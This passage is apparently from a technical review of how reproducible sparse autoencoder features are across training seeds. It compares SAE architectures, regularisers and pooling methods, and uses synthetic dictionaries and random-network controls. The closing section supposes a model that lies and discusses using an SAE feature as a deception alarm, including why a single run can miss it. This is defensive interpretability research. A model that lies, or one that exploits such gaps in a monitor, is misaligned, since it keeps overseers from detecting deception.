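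JumpReLU offers a better compromise than either. With 93 active features, it explains as much variance as TopK does with 80, and its unstable share is 3.8 percent, compared with 11.8 percent for TopK. Its stable share is about ten percentage points higher.

### Why another study found TopK more stable

Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. Earlier work that they cite had found more than 90 percent of features shared between runs on GPT-2, using smaller ReLU dictionaries. Song and colleagues, by contrast, argue that TopK is the more consistent choice and that high consistency is attainable. They measured the MCC, the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching, for seven architectures:

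| Architecture | Pythia 160M | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

A gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. A Matryoshka SAE nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-Anneal gradually changes the L1 penalty into one closer to a count of active features. All SAEs were trained on 500 million tokens, with 16,384 features and three seeds for Pythia, and 65,536 features and two seeds for Gemma.

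The difference in metrics doesn't explain the conflict, although an MCC of 0.82 is not the same as sharing 82 percent of features. In the ReLU runs of Gerasimov and colleagues with 62 active features, 81 percent of features had a match of at least 0.7 in at least 95 percent of the other runs. The average similarity to the best match must therefore be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.54, even if all the other similarities were zero. This exceeds the 0.47 that Song and colleagues found for ReLU on Pythia, so the SAEs must have differed. ReLU also remained the most stable at the other cosine cutoffs that Gerasimov and colleagues tried.

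Dead features, which are almost never active, probably explain part of the difference. Song and colleagues report that their ReLU SAEs had many dead features, which lowered the MCC. Suppose half the features are dead and still point in random directions. With 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour in another random dictionary. If the live half matches with an average cosine of 0.8, the MCC is 0.47, even though the live features agree well.

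The ReLU SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues can't have had many dead features with random directions, because those would count as unstable, and only 0.3 percent of the features, about 50, were unstable. Their training included an extra loss that trains dead features to reconstruct whatever the active ones miss. Song and colleagues left this loss out of their TopK SAEs, which had few dead features anyway.

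The SAEs in the table also differ in their number of active features, because Song and colleagues tried several settings for each architecture and reported the one with the highest MCC. On Pythia, the best TopK setting was k = 20, the lowest they tried. In the GPT-2 experiments, a lower k made TopK more stable but worsened its reconstruction. They don't report explained variance, so it is unclear how much reconstruction suffered at each architecture's best setting. The best ReLU setting on Pythia used the strongest sparsity penalty they tried, and an even stronger one might have scored higher.

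The studies also used different language models. Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found ReLU more stable than TopK on GPT-2, while Song and colleagues found the reverse on Pythia and Gemma. The ranking can depend on the language model or the dictionary size, since JumpReLU came second to last on Pythia but almost tied with BatchTopK for second place on Gemma.

Stability also varies widely among TopK SAEs, so the architecture alone is a poor guide to how stable an SAE will be. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on Pythia 70M, an even smaller model. Without their changes to the training, features had an average similarity of at most 0.32 to their best match in another run, compared with an MCC of 0.82 for TopK on Pythia 160M. The difference in metric can't explain this gap either, because matching features one-to-one, as MCC does, could only lower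 the 0.32.

Song and colleagues also attribute the 30 percent overlap reported by Paulo and Belrose to "Standard SAEs", their name for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. This is probably a mistake, because Paulo and Belrose describe their own SAEs as TopK and contrast them with the ReLU SAEs in earlier studies, though they don't state the architecture next to the 30 percent figure. If so, the attribution makes TopK look like the solution to a problem that the original study found in TopK SAEs.

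A fair test would train both architectures on the same language model, handle dead features the same way, and match either the number of active features or the explained variance. It would also report agreement separately for live features. On current evidence, ReLU autoencoders are more stable on GPT-2 but reconstruct the data less well, and how far this applies to other models is uncertain.

### Training for more agreement

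If many dictionaries fit the data about equally well, an additional constraint can make runs more likely to choose the same one. Jedryszek and Crook tried a standard method from machine learning, which penalises large weights. They added

λ(‖W‖² + ‖D‖²)

to the training loss, where ‖W‖² and ‖D‖² are the sums of the squared encoder and decoder weights. Because they also held each decoder column at length one, ‖D‖² was constant and the penalty affected only the encoder.

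With the penalty, the share of live features in TopK SAEs on Pythia 70M that met the strict criterion across three seeds rose from less than 2 percent to about 35 percent. The average similarity to the best match rose to about 0.7. However, about 90 percent of the features were dead with the penalty. With k = 40, only 1,699 of the 16,384 remained live.

The penalty increased the number of shared features from about 330 (2 percent of 16,384) to about 600 (35 percent of 1,699). A large part of the rise in the percentage comes from removing features that weren't shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect, but didn't test, that an SAE with about 1,500 features and no penalty would learn similar ones. If so, the penalty is mostly an automatic way to choose a smaller dictionary.

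They also tested steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activity while it generates text, to see whether the output changes as the feature's description predicts. With the penalty, the success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent, counting only features for which an automatic method produced a valid description. All 300 sampled features had a valid description without the penalty, but only 185 did with it. If the other 115 count as failures, the success rate rises only to 8.0 percent.

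Another approach is to anchor each dictionary element to archetypes, reference points derived from the training data, which leaves less for the starting weights to determine. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), by Fel and colleagues, introduced this method with tests on vision models. Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on language model activity but couldn't get competitive reconstruction, and Song and colleagues warn that such geometric constraints may limit what the dictionary can represent.

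A third method gives the features a fixed order. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trains the SAE so that the first few features alone reconstruct the data as well as possible, then a larger set that includes them, and so on. Matching features between runs already removes differences in order, but this objective can also determine feature directions that would otherwise be arbitrary.

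If two Gaussian sources lie at right angles, with variances 2 and 1, and we ignore the requirement that activations can't be negative, two features reconstruct the data perfectly at any rotation. If the first feature must also reconstruct the data as well as possible by itself, it has to point along the stronger source, where it leaves an error of 1, compared with 1.5 at 45 degrees. PCA chooses its first direction by the same criterion, so the ordered method can go wrong as PCA did in the microphone example.

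Gerasimov and colleagues say the ordered method improves consistency, but related designs have given mixed results. HierarchicalTopK was more stable than TopK in their experiments but explained less variance. Matryoshka BatchTopK, which also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the data, scored well below ordinary BatchTopK on both models that Song and colleagues tested.

Gerasimov and colleagues also changed how the training loss measures reconstruction errors. Ordinary squared error gives little weight to directions in which the data barely vary, so features there may be poorly determined. If r is the reconstruction error and Σ the covariance of the data, they minimised

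rᵀ(Σ + λI)^(−α) r

where I is the identity matrix and the small constant λ prevents division by values near zero. Setting α to 0 gives ordinary squared error, while α = 1 is close to training on whitened data. In that case, an error of 0.1 in a direction with variance 0.01 counts about as much as an error of 1 in a direction with variance 1. Increasing α could reduce instability, but it substantially lowered explained variance.

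Mutual Feature Regularization, by Marks and colleagues, trains several SAEs at once and encourages them to learn similar features. Jedryszek and Crook say the method is motivated by the idea that features found in several runs are more likely to correspond to genuine factors in the data. But rewarding agreement during training may also make spurious features recur more often. If it does, the likelihood ratio moves closer to 1, and agreement becomes weaker evidence that a feature is genuine. For example, giving every run the same seed would make them agree perfectly, whether or not their features were genuine.

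This concern also applies, less strongly, to the other constraints. An archetype or a fixed order is the same in every run, so a feature may recur because of the constraint rather than the data. Showing that such a method finds better features requires a test other than agreement between seeds, such as recovery of a known dictionary from synthetic data.

### Varying the data as well as the seed

The experiments described so far test only algorithmic stability, so they do not show how much the features would change with a different sample of text.

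Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Cho and colleagues, who found that SAEs were more stable across seeds when they were trained on text that the language model had generated itself. This compares two kinds of training text, so it doesn't measure how much the features vary between samples of the same kind.

A bootstrap test should resample whole documents rather than single tokens, because tokens from the same document are correlated, like neighbouring points in a brain recording.

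With language models, researchers often don't need the bootstrap because more text is available. Gerasimov and colleagues drew their training data from a sample of about 10 billion tokens of web text, enough for ten runs of 1 billion tokens with no documents in common. The main extra work would be computing GPT-2's activity separately for each run, a step that runs on the same text can share.

The most informative design would compare pairs of runs that differ only in seed with pairs that differ in both seed and data. If the first kind shared 75 percent of their features and the second kind 60 percent, the difference of 15 percentage points would come from the sample. If both kinds shared 75 percent, the sample would make little difference, and the starting weights would be enough to explain the disagreement. Pairs with the same seed and different data would be harder to interpret because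 the common starting weights could produce agreement, as they may have done in Gemma Scope.

For typical features, the sample may have little effect. In the GPT-2 experiments, unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, or 1.8 million times in a billion tokens. A new sample of that size would contain plenty of examples, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason these features don't recur. The plateau at 8 percent also supports this conclusion.

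Sampling should matter more for rare features. On Pythia 160M, Song and colleagues found 127 features that were active 0.1 to 2.4 times per million tokens, or 50 to 1,200 times in their training data. If a feature's 50 activations all came from one long document, a bootstrap sample could easily miss them, just as resampling people could miss a brain source active in only one person.

Features that come from duplicated text could also look more reliable than they are. If one website repeats the same licence notice thousands of times, an SAE may learn a feature for it, and that feature could reappear under every seed. Training on a sample without that website would show whether the feature depends on it.

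## What separates stable autoencoder features from unstable ones

Stability is evidence that a feature is genuine only if spurious features recur less often, which ICA researchers can seldom check. Sparse autoencoders are easier to check because researchers have tested them on synthetic data with a known dictionary and on an untrained language model. Researchers have also removed stable and unstable features to see what changes, and compared the subspaces the features span.

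### Synthetic data with a known dictionary

In the small test described earlier, with 16 true elements in eight dimensions, Song and colleagues compared each learned dictionary with the true one. The MCC was 0.97 for a TopK autoencoder and 0.63 for a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty. Random directions match fairly well in so few dimensions, and two random dictionaries of this size have an MCC of about 0.6. The ReLU autoencoder therefore recovered little, if any, of the true dictionary.

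Song and colleagues also trained each kind of autoencoder with five seeds. The MCC between runs rose and levelled off together with the MCC against the true dictionary, and the two ended at similar values. They conclude that agreement between runs can serve as a proxy for recovery of the true dictionary when that dictionary is unknown.

This relationship is partly geometric. If two learned features each lie within 10 degrees of the same true feature, they lie within 20 degrees of each other, so runs that recover the true features closely must agree. But runs can also agree because they share an error.

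The link also weakens when the dictionary has the wrong size. With 160 features for 80 true elements, the MCC was 0.95 against the truth but only 0.77 between runs. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to the selection ambiguity described earlier. Surplus features also lower only the score between runs, because it averages over all 160 features, while the score against the truth averages over only the best 80 matches.

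With 80 features for 800 true elements, the scores were 0.75 and 0.60. These scores are less impressive than they look, because 80 random directions would score about 0.67 against 800 true ones in 20 dimensions, the number Song and colleagues used in a close variant of this test.

When an autoencoder has fewer features than there are true elements, most of its features go to the common elements. One test used 80 learned features and 800 true elements. The elements were split into ten equal groups, with the most common group appearing ten times as often as the rarest. The number of learned features per group grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 of the 80 features and the rarest gets fewer than two. The autoencoder also recovered the common groups better.

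More frequent features are also more stable on real text. On Pythia 160M, the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 with their matches in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent. An unstable feature may therefore correspond to something real that doesn't occur often enough for every run to learn it well.

### Choosing the wrong k

Song and colleagues also tested values of k that differ from the true number of active elements. They used 40 true elements in eight dimensions, with eight active at a time, and trained TopK autoencoders with k from 2 to 16. Recovery was best at k = 8 and fell sharply for smaller values but slowly for larger ones, so they advise choosing a k slightly too high when in doubt.

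This test is hard to generalise from. If weights can be negative, any eight linearly independent directions reproduce any point in eight dimensions, so a perfect fit with k = 8 doesn't require the true dictionary. The spark condition would need 16 linearly independent columns, which is impossible here.

Song and colleagues suggest that a k that is too low may produce features that are consistent but incomplete. They plot only recovery of the truth for this test, not agreement between runs, but a small example shows how it could happen. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data contain three kinds of points:

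| Active features | Point | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Both | (1, 1) | 70% |
| Only the first | (1, 0) | 20% |
| Only the second | (0, 1) | 10% |

An autoencoder with two features, no bias and k = 1 reconstructs the data best with one feature along (1, 0) and the other at 47 degrees, close to the diagonal. These features leave less than 3 percent of the total squared length unexplained. The true dictionary would leave 41 percent unexplained, because it could reproduce only half of every (1, 1) point.

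Every run that reaches this optimum returns the same two features, so the MCC between runs is 1, but the MCC with the true features is 0.87. The second learned feature is a mixture, yet its cosine with (0, 1) is 0.73, which would pass the usual cutoff of 0.7. The reconstruction error is also too small to be much help in detecting the mixture, although a second fit with k = 2 could reach zero error.

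Song and colleagues also suggest trying several values of k and looking for high agreement. This could favour values that are too low, because the lowest values of k gave the highest agreement on Pythia and GPT-2. However, it doesn't always favour the smallest k, since agreement on Gemma 2 2B peaked at k = 80 even though lower values were available.

### What happens when features are removed

A language model has no known dictionary to compare features against, but researchers can still test how much a feature matters. Gerasimov and colleagues set selected features to zero in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, reconstructed the activations from the remaining features and measured the explained variance. They then put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

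One test removed stable features, and the other removed four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. On average, a stable feature was active on 0.44 percent of tokens, more than twice as often as an unstable one, so the unstable features removed accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations as the stable ones. Even so, removing them barely changed the explained variance and made predictions only modestly worse, while removing far fewer stable features worsened both much more.

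Unstable features also make up a small part of the code. On a typical token, about three of the 64 active features are unstable and about 38 are stable.

These results show that stable features matter more, but not that they are more genuine. Training reduces reconstruction error, so it favors features that reduce it a lot, and different runs are more likely to find them. The test also averages over ordinary text, so a feature that matters only in rare situations would hardly affect the result.

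Stable features were also much more likely to have a close match in an autoencoder trained on GPT-2's next layer. This test is somewhat different because the second autoencoder learns from different activity. But strong, frequent features would be easier to find in both layers, so the same caution applies.

### What the features respond to

To find out what stable and unstable features represent, Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model write a short explanation of each feature from passages that activate it. The model then used the explanation to predict which other passages would activate the feature, and its accuracy is the detection score. Perfect scores were about 4.5 times as common among stable features as among unstable ones.

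Explanations for unstable features also mentioned substrings more often, while those for stable features mentioned phrases more often. Among explanations with a detection score above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of those for unstable features and 11 percent of those for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4 and 32 percent, respectively. A typical unstable feature responded to words starting with "Tro", and a typical stable one to "no longer" and similar expressions. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups in 88 of 100 cases using only the explanations.

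A feature for words starting with "Tro" may still be genuine, since a language model has to handle spelling. There are thousands of possible letter combinations, so an autoencoder with limited space might learn a different selection in each run.

Paulo and Belrose looked at the explanations of features that appeared in only one of their runs. Features found in more runs had higher detection scores on average, but many one-run features also scored well. One that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases scored 0.87, against an average of 0.72 for all features. Its partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. This example isn't typical, because Paulo and Belrose chose it for the large difference between the two scores, but it supports their conclusion that a single run misses some interpretable features.

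A low cosine usually means that the matched features represent different things. Song and colleagues had a language model rate how similar the explanations of matched features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine below 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3. However, the ratings compare only two features at a time, so they can't show whether several features in the second run together represent what one feature does in the first.

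### A language model that has learned nothing

A good explanation is weaker evidence that a feature is real if spurious features often have one too. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training the same kind of autoencoder on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Many of the autoencoder's features still had high detection scores. They cite an earlier study by Heap and colleagues that also found plausible explanations for features of randomly initialised models.

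Even a random network processes different words differently, so a feature can respond reliably to a particular word and get an accurate explanation. The explanation describes what activates the feature but does not show what the network has learned.

Stability distinguished the trained GPT-2 from the random one. In the trained network, a large share of features remained stable over a wide range of cosine cutoffs. In the random network, the stable share was much smaller, and most features were unstable. The random network therefore provides an estimate, missing from most ICA studies, of how often features recur when there is no learned structure to find.

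The estimate covers only one kind of spurious feature. The merged feature in the example with k = 1 comes from real structure in the data and a wrong setting, and it recurs every time. A random network can't show how common such errors are in a trained one. High stability is therefore good evidence that a feature reflects something the network learned, but weaker evidence that the autoencoder has separated it correctly.

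### Unstable features in a reproducible subspace

Two ICA runs can recover the same plane but different axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for a similar pattern among unstable autoencoder features by measuring how many dimensions the features occupy and whether those dimensions are the same in every run.

The effective rank of a set of vectors is 100 if they are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, and lower if some of those directions dominate. For sets of equal size, it was about 450 to 500 for unstable features and 620 for stable ones, out of 768 dimensions. The unstable features are therefore concentrated in fewer directions, but they still cover much of the space. A random direction would have about 60 percent of its squared length in a 450-dimensional subspace.

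Unstable features occupied a similar region across seeds. Their main directions in one run captured the unstable features of another run almost as well as those of the original run. A simple classifier trained on one run to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions alone also worked nearly as well on other runs, with an F1 score of about 0.7. F1 combines the share of unstable features that the classifier finds with the share of its "unstable" labels that are correct. Labelling every feature unstable would give an F1 of only about 0.2.

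Unstable features thus fall in a reproducible region of the space rather than at random. This doesn't show that the region contains genuine features, because noise that varies more in some directions than in others could also place unstable features there in every run.

To see whether a shared subspace could produce this pattern, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary of 100 elements in 32 dimensions. Eighty elements pointed in general directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight elements. The autoencoders recovered the 80 general elements almost perfectly under every seed. Features for the 20 elements in the plane reappeared with a probability of about 0.25 and matched the true elements less well. Here, stability correctly separated the features that training had recovered from the rest.

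Rotation within the plane can't easily explain a probability as low as 0.25. A cosine threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees on either side, or a quarter of the circle. If another run had just one feature in the plane, at a random angle, that feature would match with probability 0.25. With five such features, the probability of at least one match would be 0.77. Either the autoencoders learned very few features in the plane, or the learned features also mixed in directions from outside it.

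It was also possible to identify the 20 elements. If each data point's eight elements are chosen at random from the 100, about a third of the points contain exactly one element from the plane. Subtracting the other seven leaves that element by itself. Gerasimov and colleagues applied this idea to points where exactly one unstable feature was active. They added that feature's direction back to the reconstruction error and clustered the results. The cluster centres were closer to the true elements than the learned features were.

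The synthetic data contained information about the individual elements, but ordinary training failed to use it. With two Gaussian sources, by contrast, no method based on their distribution can find the axes. The repair required knowing how many elements to look for, and it didn't improve the autoencoder's reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that their model shows one way instability can arise and doesn't prove that this explains every unstable feature in a language model.

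### Concepts that lie on curves

Some concepts may not correspond to single directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B represents days of the week, colours, ages and temperatures. The activity for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, which they call a manifold. Moving the activity gradually from the centre for "Wednesday" to the centre for "Thursday" changed the model's output gradually, so the model uses these shapes.

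They describe two ways an autoencoder can represent such a curve. In the first, a small group of features spans the subspace that contains the whole curve, and the same group is active at every point. In the second, which they call tiling, each feature covers one stretch of the curve. In practice they mostly found mixtures of the two.

Different sets of directions can span the same subspace, and the boundaries between the stretches can shift. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may therefore return different but equally valid features. If so, a feature's failure to recur is not evidence that the concept behind it is spurious.

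How much instability this can explain depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose a concept forms a circle in a plane and eight features divide it into equal arcs. If a second run shifts the boundaries by half an arc, each feature is still within 22.5 degrees of its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.92, so all eight count as stable. Now suppose two runs each use ten perpendicular directions to span the same ten-dimensional subspace, with a random rotation between them. A feature from the first run then has a match in the second only about 8 percent of the time.

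If this account is right, small groups of features should recur as groups even when their members don't. The 450-dimensional subspace measured on GPT-2 is too large to test this because it could hold many unrelated concepts. Bhalla and colleagues find such groups in one dictionary by looking for features that tend to be active together or to exclude each other. Applying this method to dictionaries trained with several seeds and comparing the groups' subspaces would be a more direct test.

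### Different features with the same effect

If runs produce different features for the same structure, some functional measurements might still stay the same. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, report such a result for networks that solve physical equations, such as the heat equation. They trained three networks for each of six equations, and three autoencoders on each network.

The autoencoders agreed poorly. After one-to-one matching, the average cosine similarity was between 0.33 and 0.37, and fewer than 2 percent of features had a match above 0.7. Random dictionaries of this size would average about 0.25. The low agreement isn't surprising, because about 77 to 141 of the 512 features were active at a time in a layer with only 128 dimensions, and the spark condition can't hold there with more than 64 active features.

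Patil and colleagues then removed single features from the network's activity and measured where its output changed. For the heat equation, 80 percent of the change fell within 17 percent of the region of space and time they examined, compared with 70 percent when they removed a principal component. They conclude that this concentration belongs to the network's own representation, because it was stable while the individual features were not.

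The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The paper bases its claim of stability on different seeds of the physics network, not of the autoencoder, so it doesn't test whether the effect survives a change of features. It reports standard deviations below 0.05 for four of the six equations, but those in its main results table range from 0.11 to 0.33. The comparison with control features is also unclear, because the paper's definition counts negative values as favourable while its text treats positive values as favourable.

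Even if the features' effects on the output were about equally concentrated under every seed, that result would be hard to interpret. In this setup, the change in the output at each point equals the feature's activation there times a constant, so a feature that is active only in a small region can change the output only in that region. If the autoencoders are equally sparse under every seed, their features' effects will be about equally concentrated, whatever the features represent. A better test would check whether the features that best match a given physical quantity change the output in the same places under all three autoencoder seeds.

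### Pooling features from several runs

Researchers can combine several trained autoencoders, as ICASSO combines ICA runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many autoencoder runs on GPT-2, dropping any feature that had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one already in the pool. They then built a new autoencoder from the 16,384 features that had appeared in the most runs and trained it briefly on about 2 million tokens.

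The new autoencoder explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. A modest number of source runs gave most of the benefit. An autoencoder built from the least common features instead did worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time. This suggests that rarely recurring features make a poor dictionary by themselves.

The pooled autoencoder did about as well as an ordinary one on a standard set of tests. Its average detection score was 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary one. It did slightly better on a test of whether one feature is enough to identify a concept, and slightly worse on the other two tests.

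Some instability remains after pooling. In one example, every selected feature had appeared in roughly 30 percent or more of the runs, but the brief training moved some of them towards directions that recur less often. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as a sign that less stable directions help with reconstruction and aren't accidents.

Selecting features by recurrence also can't show that recurrence is a good criterion. If every run with k = 1 contains the merged feature from the earlier example, the pool will contain it too. Pooling does allow the inclusion of features that any single run might have missed, but it requires training several autoencoders.

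### Two views of what features are

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder's features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of a model's activity, not a complete list of the features the model uses. They compare finding features to dividing a space into categories, which one can divide further in many ways. On this view, disagreement between runs is no reason to discard an autoencoder that works well for its purpose.

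Song and colleagues reply that a decomposition is much more useful if it is stable. Interpreting features takes a lot of effort, and researchers can reuse that work only if the next run contains the same features. If someone trains an autoencoder on private data and publishes the explanations, outsiders can't check them against the data, so agreement across runs is one of the few signs of reliability they have. Song and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is difficult on real data, but they consider an MCC of about 0.8 evidence that high agreement is attainable.

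The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a decomposition can be stable without being the only reasonable one, as PCA shows. They differ on how much of the disagreement between runs better training could remove. Changing the architecture or pooling runs improves stability, which supports Song and colleagues' position, at least for common features. But longer training did not remove the instability on GPT-2, and if concepts lie on curves, even very good training will leave some freedom in the choice of features.

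Suppose a developer uses a feature that is active when a model lies as a safety alarm. The feature doesn't have to appear in autoencoders trained with other seeds, because the developer keeps using the same autoencoder. The alarm works if the feature is active when the model lies and inactive otherwise, which the developer can test on examples where they already know whether the model lied.

The developer needs more evidence to claim that the model itself represents lying along this one direction, or that removing the direction stops the model from lying. Another run might divide the same behaviour among several features, and removing one of them could leave the rest intact. Song and colleagues argue that anyone who uses features for safety verification should define how much stability is sufficient and measure it. The developer would also have to test how the intervention changes the model's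 behaviour, since a stable feature can still be a mixture.

Claims that depend on a complete list of features are the hardest to support. If an autoencoder contains no feature for lying, the model may have none, or the autoencoder may have failed to learn it in this run. A feature that appears in 30 percent of runs has a 70 percent chance of being absent from a single run, but only a 3 percent chance of being absent from all of ten runs. For a feature that appears in 5 percent of runs, the chance of being absent from all ten is 60 percent. Features for rare behaviour are probably among the less stable ones, because stability depends strongly on frequency. If the model represents lying along a curve or across a group of features, a search for a single feature could fail in every run.
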